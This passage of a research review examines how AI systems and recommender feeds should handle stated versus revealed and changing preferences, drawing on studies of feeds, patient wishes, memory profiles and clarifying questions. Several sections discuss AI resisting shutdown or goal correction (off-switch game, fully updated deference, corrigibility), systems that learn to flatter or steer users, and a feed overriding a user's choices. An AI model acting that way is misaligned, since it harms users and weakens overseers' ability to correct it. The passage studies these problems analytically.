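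The model needs its own normative assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self's as an obstacle. They also give the forward-looking self control over whether to visit the platform. The model is therefore better at explaining why someone keeps scrolling late at night than why they opened the app.

### Engagement compared with what users said

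*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a real feed departed from what its users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

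Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). The conflict was mainly over politics, and even there the difference in ratings was modest, so these results don't support the idea that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

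The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences, using the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Many people's twenty or so tweets may have included no civil ones from their opponents, so a real platform with more tweets to choose from could get a different result.

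A more recent study suggests one reason why engagement can mislead. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026) reports on research led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein, who collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in 2024 and surveyed them about their values. People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15).

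People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but they replied more to posts that clashed with their values, probably because people reply when they are annoyed. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but according to X's documentation, a reply could have up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum weight, replies would account for about two thirds of the total weight if every other interaction counted the same as a like.

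This part of the problem is a practical limit, because the platform already records likes and could give angry replies less weight. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in August 2026 that the company had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He said this had greatly reduced the amount of such content.

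### Feeds that use stated preferences

Platforms have started to use people's survey answers to rank content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. According to these answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as interesting to a viewer actually were. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, so showing people more of what they say interests them doesn't have to reduce engagement.

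Most viewers rarely answer a survey, so the model learns from everyone's answers how behaviour relates to interest and applies that relationship to each user. This is again an assumption about how people in general behave. If people who watch a video to the end usually say it interested them, the model will tend to treat the woman's viewing at 1 a.m. as interest too. It might be right, but she could find the videos fascinating and still want to be asleep, and Meta's question doesn't measure whether she wants to be watching.

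The wording of the question therefore matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions on a large platform, with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each. They asked viewers whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They chose the last question because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. The woman could truthfully answer "very likely" to that question and "not at all" when asked if the video was worth her time. A platform that used her first answer would be following her prediction of what she will do rather than a statement of what she wants.

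Another approach is to let people describe the feed they want. Facebook began accepting written instructions for its feeds in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. Those who set up their feed manually were almost evenly split, preferring their own feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. People apparently leave out some of what they want from a feed unless somebody helps them describe it.

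People also forget to use the controls they have. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks brief questions while people scroll. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests avoiding such clips. It then adds and removes videos, and imitates the user's clicks to steer YouTube's own algorithm. The researchers tested it on 15 people over ten days against a version in which users had to take the initiative.

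People who received prompts revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times for those who didn't. Videos they wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the group without prompts. Because both groups could state preferences, the results support reminding people of their wishes but don't show how either feed compares with an ordinary one. Barua and colleagues argue that people often haven't worked out what they want from a feed, so some of the recorded preferences may have formed in response to the prompts.

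None of these studies shows whether people who said they wanted to sleep slept more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning several thousand people to either a feed that follows their stated wishes or their usual one, then measuring sleep and regret over some months. An experiment of that size is feasible. For at least a week, 9,386 people in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) kept an extension that could rerank their feeds, although the reranking was meant to reduce polarisation rather than give each person the feed they asked for.

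### Whether the stated wish should take priority

The best reason to prioritize the woman's stated wish is that she can consider her whole night when she states it, including how she will feel at work the next day, whereas at 1 a.m. she is deciding whether to watch one more video. She may also regret the scrolling each morning and never regret having slept, which would suggest that she stands by her stated wish more than her wish to keep scrolling.

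But stating a wish is much easier than acting on it. At noon, she gives up nothing by saying she wants an early night. If she looks after small children, the hour after midnight may be the only time she has to herself, and she may say she wants sleep because she thinks she ought to. Her behaviour would then be better evidence than her words of what matters to her.

People's answers about news raise the same concern. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person, partly to discourage answers meant to make themselves look good. Participants rated their feeds as better and more satisfying than one designed for engagement. Their ratings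 show what they think a good feed looks like, but not that they would be happier using it. The study can't show how common the conflict is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have it.

Many heavy users don't seem to feel such a conflict. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. People who like these feeds may use them more, or using them may have changed what people like. Either way, a designer who assumes that heavy use is a weakness would be wrong about many heavy users.

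It is also dangerous to be too sure that someone is acting against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system tries to maximise the reward function of someone it models as irrational, it can gain by taking control of that person's choices. A feed that assumes the woman wants sleep could lock her out at midnight without asking. If she complained, the system could treat that as another sign of temptation, and nothing she did would count against the assumption.

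A platform can avoid some of this by treating her statement as an instruction instead of evidence. If she asks for a lock at midnight and can remove it whenever she likes, the platform doesn't need to know whether she scrolls from desire, temptation or habit. Her request has authority because she made the decision, as with a signed advance directive. This works even if she had no settled wish before the platform offered her the lock.

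The conflict returns if she removes the lock at 1 a.m. every night. She may have changed her mind, or she may be giving in to the same temptation. The platform could let her choose a ten-minute delay before the lock opens, on the theory that an impulse is more likely to fade in that time than a considered wish. The delay would probably help many people, but it relies on another assumption about how people in general behave, and her impulses may last an hour.

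## Systems that serve people whose preferences change

Someone who sets a lock at noon and removes it at 1 a.m. has two conflicting wishes within a day. Over months or years, an earlier wish may disappear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both her earlier instruction and her later one.

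The assistant may also have helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### When actions can change the person

AI researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, s, and takes an action, a, which affects the next state. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to earn the highest total. The dynamic-reward version that Carroll and colleagues propose adds θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the process moves according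 to

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a will leave the world in state s′ and the person in state θ′. An action can therefore change both what happens to her and how she scores it. The same event can have several scores, so the designer has to choose which scores count before the system can maximise anything.

Suppose that a woman left to herself gets A in each of two periods and values it at 1 each time. A system could instead push her towards B by giving her B in both periods. B is worth 0 to her in the first period, but by the second she values it at 3 and no longer cares about A. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which score the two options like this:

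| Objective | Whose preferences count | A twice | B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | 2 | 3 |
| Final | Hers at the end | 2 | 6 |
| Initial | Hers at the start | 2 | 0 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | 2 | 0 |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | 2 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one period ahead | 1 | 0 |
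| Privileged | Whichever set the designer considers correct | 2 or 0 | 0 or 6 |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may score lower than without the system | Allowed | Not allowed |

The real-time and final objectives both favour the push, and some developers already use something close to them. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period adds up the user's reactions as they occur, so it roughly follows the real-time objective. Standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has had its effect. Even that judgement may come too early. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to reconsider 71 conversations with AI models after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. When people changed their trust rating for an answer,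 they usually lowered it.

Judging by the woman's initial preferences rules out the push, but it also ignores changes she makes herself. Suppose a friend introduces her to B after the first period, and she comes to value it at 3 and A at 0. Switching to B would now give her 3 instead of 0. But by her initial preferences, A twice scores 2 and A followed by B scores 1, so the system keeps giving her A. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. ParetoUD, which they devised to avoid harming any version of the person, has the same problem here. If she would have kept getting A without the system, switching to B makes things worse by her old preferences, so the system isn't allowed to switch.

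The natural-shifts and constrained objectives handle both cases correctly, since they block the push and allow the switch. But they don't reward helping someone change for the better, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The constrained version is so strict that in most of the paper's examples the best policy it allows is to do nothing. The natural-shifts version can still cause harm. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without help he never tries, so he keeps wanting it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

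Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent undue influence either. A system that looks only one period ahead would choose A for the woman in the example. With a longer horizon, even a slight gain can justify pushing her toward B. If she came to value B at only 1.1 per period, pushing her would produce a higher total than choosing A from the twelfth period onwards. But a system with a short horizon also ignores later harm. Clickbait pleases people briefly and then makes them distrust the recommendations, and a system that looks only one period ahead will keep choosing it.

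Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. More data about the woman wouldn't solve this, because the analysis already assumes that the system knows every set of preferences she could have and how each action would change them. The scores would also be the same whether B was conspiracy videos or the cello, though most people would judge the push differently.

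### Different ways of changing

A designer could choose between the old preferences and the new ones by asking what the person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Preferences of this kind are often called informed preferences, and they could be the privileged set in the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a model of informed preferences should work well when the facts change and her reasons stay the same, but badly when her reasons change.

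| Kind of change | Example | Can a model of informed preferences absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | She stops eating a fish after learning that it contains mercury | Yes, because she wanted to stay healthy all along |
| Drift | Over ten years she loses her taste for loud concerts | No, because no fact explains it, though recent data can track it |
| Adaptation | She moves to a village with no cinema and stops missing films | Partly. It can predict that she will adapt, but not whether her contentment is a reason to leave things as they are |
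| Reflection | She concludes that caring about animals means giving up meat | Partly, if her values support only one conclusion |
| Deliberate self-change | She goes to the opera every month to learn to love it | Only if it also includes what she wants to want |
| Transformative experience | She has a child | No, because the experience changes the values she would use to judge it |

Deliberate self-change is also hard to represent in the dynamic-reward model. Its reward functions score events but, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Someone learning to love opera may be bored tonight and still want the assistant to book next month's tickets, but a system that based its choices on her enjoyment so far would stop booking them.

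The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can understand it only by having it and it also changes what matters most to them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman without children can read about how satisfied other parents are, but she can't know what being a parent will be like for her. A model that adds all the available facts to her present preferences produces the judgement of a well-informed person without children, while one that uses parents' ratings produces the judgement of people who have already changed. More data wouldn't remove this limit, because the wishes she would have as a parent don't exist yet. Paul suggests that she can instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become.

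Because preferences change over time and between contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy a person's preferences. A good human assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, then order the food if she still wanted it, which seems sensible. But the standards would come from agreement among many people, so they would cover how to treat someone who has changed her mind without showing whether Alice has changed hers.

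### How often patients change their minds

Designers could treat these cases as exceptions if preferences rarely changed. The longest record of people being asked about their preferences repeatedly comes from patients, because an advance directive is useful only if the person's wishes last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of end-of-life care preferences stayed the same. Wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it.

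A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much more change. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

Part of the difference comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after a single change, so patients who were interviewed more often had more chances to be counted. Suppose every patient has a settled wish but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. After two interviews, 18% would appear to have changed at least once, and after five interviews 41% would. Among the better studies in the review, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview. The length of the follow-up made no clear difference,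 which is what we would expect if many of the changes were noise or brief swings in mood. But that analysis included only 15 studies and could easily have missed slower change. Murali and colleagues also mention a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

A stable average can hide a lot of individual change. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At the start, 43% rated extending their life as important, and at the end 39% did. But among the 54 people with ratings at every interview, 39% changed their rating. A model of the group could have stayed nearly right while missing changes in more than a third of its members. Comfort was the most stable of the six preferences, with 86% giving it a consistent rating.

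### Wanting something different from AI

People's preferences about AI systems can also change within weeks of using them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Overall, the share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People answered the two questions separately, so they could choose both.)

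Preference for AI rose 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. The difference of about 13 points is a reasonable estimate of how much the personal conversations influenced the group, but it doesn't show which individuals were influenced. If one participant came to prefer AI, her record would look the same whether the conversations had changed her or she would have changed anyway. This matters for the natural-shifts and constrained objectives, because both require the system to know how a person would have developed without it. Nobody can observe that for a particular user, although a trial can estimate it for a group.

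Some of this influence may be learning. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people chatted for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, even if they had asked for a human. Of the people assigned to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a stranger. If people had underestimated the AI and then corrected their view, a model of informed preferences could account for the change.

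Other evidence is harder to explain as people learning that a product is good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used models that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, these people came to enjoy the models less, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. They showed no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. If they had only learned that the models were good, we would expect them to go on enjoying them.

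Personalisation may matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's survey answers, and the third's had no personal information. People felt closer to the model over the five days, by similar amounts in all three groups. They also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose model had the survey summary. The study had no comparison group without AI, so some of these changes could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

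### Predicting a change of mind

If people tend to change in similar ways, a system could use data about them to predict how someone will revise her wishes. It might even predict this better than she would, since people tend to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Psychologists call this projection bias.

None of the nine studies in Murali and colleagues' review that examined demographics found that age or gender predicted which patients' preferences would change. Health, mood and understanding of the prognosis were more often associated with change, but the studies frequently didn't establish its direction. A system for predicting these changes would therefore need a good deal of information about the patient's current condition, since her demographic type would be a poor guide. Even then, it might predict that she would reconsider but not what she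 would decide.

Predictions based on events in someone's life face a similar problem. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. The figure was 45.7% with a threshold of 2 points and 69.6% with a threshold of 1 point. There was no comparison with uneventful two-week periods, so these figures can't separate the effect of an event from ordinary inconsistency. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

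Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for AI models. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, but prefers direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the promotion but doesn't say that her preference has changed. All 25 models in the main test, which are now older models, chose outdated preferences more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. The researchers also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon answered 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

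The models could clearly improve at this, but a better score wouldn't necessarily mean that they understood individuals. When human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, most of them picked the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. They had never met the user, so they were relying on shared ideas about how people change. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. In the survey, large changes followed fewer than one event in five, so an assistant that assumed one after every event would usually be wrong. (Many of the planned experiences were probably less important than a promotion, which might change people more often.)

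Shopping data can make people's preferences seem to change more often than they do. One motivation for *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommender system that learns from purchase histories how users' preferences change, was the finding that 92.2% of the items people interacted with in a given period were new to them. But someone who buys a kettle in May and a coat in June may have the same underlying preferences as before.

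### Acting on the prediction

Suppose a system predicts that 60% of people similar to the woman in the two-period example will come to love B on their own, valuing it at 3 and A at 0. The other 40% will still value A at 1 and B at 0. In the second period, the average value is 0.4 if everyone gets A and 1.8 if everyone gets B. It rises to 2.2 if the system checks what each person now wants and provides it. The forecast helps the system decide what to have ready, but acting on it without checking would give B to the 40% who still want A.

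When a decision is hard to reverse, there is a good case for using forecasts based on how other people's preferences changed. A woman who has stopped playing the piano might ask her assistant to sell it. If most people who stop want to play again within a few years, she would probably like to know that first. A friend who had seen others regret the same decision would mention it. Ignoring the evidence wouldn't be neutral, because it would treat her present lack of interest as permanent, and people tend to overestimate how much their future preferences will resemble their current ones (projection bias).

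The argument against delaying the sale is that the piano is hers and she has decided to sell it. If the assistant delays because other people came to regret selling, it gives their regrets more authority than her decision. Like Sartre's student, she still has to decide for herself, even if the forecast is correct. Her future wish to have the piano back may deserve some weight, but for now it is only a prediction.

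A forecast can also help make itself true. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in intensive care. If doctors judge a treatment futile and withdraw it, more patients with that illness die, and the deaths then make the treatment look futile. An assistant could similarly help cause the kind of shift that Shi and colleagues measured. If it predicted that a user would soon prefer to discuss her problems with AI, and so stopped suggesting that she call a friend, she might well come to prefer AI. Her data would then support the same prediction about the next user.

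Telling people about a forecast is easier to justify than acting on it for them. The assistant can tell the woman how often people regret selling their pianos, then sell hers if she still wants it sold. She can consider the figure along with her other reasons, though a confident forecast could still sway her. If she doesn't want to hear such forecasts, she can say so.

There would be little point in signing a refusal of treatment if a hospital could override it, once the patient can no longer answer, because data show that similar patients often change their minds. The same data are more useful while she still has capacity. They suggest that doctors should ask her again when her health, mood or understanding of her prognosis changes, even if the form she signed is only a few weeks old.

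## Assistants that profile their users and assistants that ask

If a user can still answer questions, an assistant can either infer what she wants from earlier conversations or ask her. Assistants with a memory usually infer it by keeping a profile, a list of statements about the user that the model reads before it answers. Unlike a personalised reward model, which describes her with numbers, a profile consists of ordinary sentences such as "is a Java developer", so she can read and correct it.

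### Profiles written from conversations

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step of this method with human judges. They collected 550 real conversations from 50 users and divided personalisation into three steps: extracting lasting facts about a user, deciding which facts matter for a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

At the first stage, a language model listed the facts, and three paid annotators marked each one as accepted, uncertain or rejected. An additional 22% of the facts from real conversations had problems, compared with facts from the synthetic conversations that most earlier studies had used. GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 disputed facts by what was wrong with them. Of these, 53.9% were overgeneralisations, such as recording that a user "is learning French" after one translation request. Another 20.3% had no support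 in the excerpt annotators saw, and 16.1% came from mistaking the content of a task for information about the user. For example, when one prompt asked for a fictional cover letter, the profile listed the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's.

A student of French and a tenant with a letter from a French landlord could make the same translation request, so you can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking, though later conversations might make it clear. The annotators couldn't tell either, because they had never met the users. They judged whether a conversation supported a statement, so some of the disputed statements may well be true.

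At the second stage, annotators and models judged 3,969 pairs of a fact and a new request. Each annotator thought about 20% of the facts should affect the answer, while the models picked 40% to 60%. One small model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the explanation could mention creative processes. The models' choices matched each other more than they matched people's, so using one model to check another would probably miss many of these errors.

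At the third stage, the models received only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be worse than generic ones or tied with them, and even the best models scored only slightly above neutral. The annotators were again judging on behalf of somebody else, and a user might have valued a detail that they didn't. But the people in the memory study described earlier, who judged answers to their own queries, did not prefer the personalised ones either.

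Part of the loss is easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels to flag unsupported facts, then sent those facts back to the original model for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Much of the first-stage loss is therefore a practical limit, since the model could avoid these errors by reading the same conversations more carefully. However, weaker statements are easier to accept. For example, "Once asked for a French translation" is accurate but of little use for predicting what the user wants next.

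Some requests also lead a model to invent details about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives models three facts about a user and asks them to write a dating profile, choose a $100 birthday gift or describe the user's apartment. A model can't describe an apartment from three unrelated facts without making something up. An invented detail that stays in memory could affect later answers, so the benchmark also tracks whether models revise an inference when the user contradicts it.

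### What an assistant gains by asking

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a system helping a person. Both score outcomes by the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. The system starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it learns more. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) associates the approach with Stuart Russell's research organisation at Berkeley.

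*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a simple version in which the system can act without consulting the person, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose a woman has talked about a week by the sea, and her assistant finds a cottage with no refunds. Booking it is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and the assistant gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The three choices are then worth

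book: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

do nothing: 0

let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 6 because she will accept the cottage if she wants it and refuse it if she doesn't. The advantage depends on how sure the assistant already is:

| Probability that she wants it | Book | Let her decide | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
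| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column compares asking with the better of booking and doing nothing. If an interruption is worth -1 to her, the assistant should ask only when the probability is between 0.1 and 0.95. It should also ask only if her answer could change what it does. If the cottage is worth either +10 or +4 to her, the assistant should book it without asking, no matter how unsure it is which. For the same reason, an assistant translating a letter usually doesn't need to know whether the user is learning French.

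These figures assume that she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is still worth 4.6 when the probability is 0.6. But if the assistant is certain that she wants the cottage, it calculates that asking is worth 9 and booking is worth 10, so by its own estimate it does better to book without asking. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a system that is too certain, and knows that the person makes mistakes, has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a system must have some uncertainty to keep deferring to a fallible person.

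### Fully updated deference

Suppose the assistant has read enough of her messages to be certain that she wants the week by the sea. Booking it right away and asking her first both score 10, so asking gains nothing, and any downside to interrupting her is a reason not to ask.

But there is a 10% chance that she has since decided to go to the mountains, in which case the cottage is worth −20 to her. Booking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and asking is worth 9. The assistant's model doesn't allow for a change of mind, so it still calculates 10 for both. If she writes "wait, don't book anything yet", the model can only treat her message as a mistake.

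This is the problem of fully updated deference, an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. A system that defers to people only to learn what they want has no reason to defer once it has finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. It might ask many questions about colours, but it would have no reason to ask whether anyone wants paperclips. Similarly, an assistant that is certain she wants the seaside might still ask which village she prefers.

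If a person's wish is fixed and the system's model includes it among the possibilities, it is reasonable to argue that a system which has learned everything correctly no longer needs to defer, because it will do what the person wants anyway. On this view, the fault lies in learning the wrong thing, which can happen with any method. But more data can make a system surer of a wrong answer, as with the woman whose system could not tell from her clicks what she wanted and what was just the pull of her phone. And if she hasn't yet decided between the sea and the mountains, the system has no correct answer to learn, even if it can predict which she will choose.

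### Keeping the system listening

The simplest fix is to let the model allow for change. Suppose the assistant assumes a 1% chance each week that she drops her plan. If she confirms it today, the probability that she still wants the cottage falls to about 0.95 after five weeks and 0.94 after six. With an interruption penalty of 1, asking again becomes worthwhile in the sixth week. The assistant's confidence declines until she confirms the plan again, so it never becomes permanently certain.

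At first, though, the 1% would probably come from how often other people change their plans. The assistant would then ask needless questions of someone who never changes her plans, and too few of someone who changes them every few days. The model also covers only the changes its designer thought of. It may allow for a switch to the mountains but not for the possibility that the user no longer wants a holiday.

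Another fix tries to make the system accept correction no matter how certain it is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal corrigible if people can change it through proper channels. It points out that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent such changes, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. The method has the system predict how much reward an action would bring if the system could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and uses this prediction to construct the new goal. This is meant to ensure that the system gains nothing by actually preventing a change. The paper reports that the method works for nearly any goal without making the system perform worse.

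This would help when the woman writes "wait", because the assistant would have no reason to ignore her. But if she changed her mind without saying so, it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to ask. Designers can handle that case by requiring approval for certain actions, however confident the model is. The rule will sometimes interrupt her unnecessarily, but it doesn't depend on the system being uncertain when it should be.

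### What an answer is worth

In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews someone about what they want before it does the task. They tried it on recommending content, judging moral questions and checking email addresses. People's answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote themselves, and they said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

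Two experiments described earlier suggest how much good answers from users could help an assistant. In one, a model that had a user's criteria could apply them almost perfectly. In the other, interviewing people about the feed they wanted worked better than leaving them to set it up themselves.

Incomplete requests are also common. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimate that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used test datasets are underspecified, meaning they have no single interpretation without more context. Their title is an example, since the answer depends on which championship and which year. Models did significantly worse on these questions. Performance consistently improved when the researchers added the missing context to the questions and kept the correct answers the same. They treat this gain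 as an upper bound, because a real assistant would first have to notice the gap, ask about it and get a usable reply.

### Asking too little and asking badly

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so recognising it doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models instructed to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

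Their remedy is to train the model with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply helps a second, fixed model predict the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability of that answer from 10% to 80%, the gain is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If a vague question gets a reply that raises it only to 12%, the gain is about 0.2. The second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when to answer without asking.

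A model can be trained this way only on requests with a known correct answer. That works when a user has left out a date, but a user who hasn't decided between the sea and the mountains has no correct answer yet. A question that helped her decide might score poorly because it didn't lead straight to the destination in the training data.

*LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks after removing information from the instructions. Each agent could question a simulated user, who could supply anything in the original instructions. Another model classified the faults in the agents' questions, and the most common was packing several questions into one. Among trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38%, and Gemini models asked too little in 31%. The rate of asking too little was 26% across all models, and 48% in trials where the task failed and the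 questions had problems. These percentages leave out trials in which the agent asked nothing, so they understate how often agents fail to ask. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The agents performed worse than they had with complete instructions, even when the user could supply everything they needed. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that give credit just for asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), for example, runs each model three times on the complete instructions. If the model asks for clarification in an incomplete version, the benchmark estimates its result as the average of those three runs. A model that succeeds in two of the three gets two thirds of a success for asking, which assumes that the reply would restore everything that was missing. *When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this assumption by continuing the conversation. Its simulated user reveals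 a missing detail only if the model asks for it, and a checklist records which details the model never obtained.

Extra questions can cause problems besides taking up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 programming tasks with missing information and measured which kinds of information most helped an agent succeed. It warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the agent can't use irrelevant replies. It also examines which questions users can answer. Some people, like the sweater shoppers described earlier, can't answer until they have seen an example or had something explained. An assistant may have to show them options first, which could also influence what they want.

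### Agents with access to a user's accounts

Profiling and asking both matter more when an assistant can spend money or write to other people. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, two personal agents launched in September 2026, can work in a user's email, calendar and shopping accounts while the user does something else. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300 and starts a refund request once the user approves.

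Both companies combine a profile with requests for approval:

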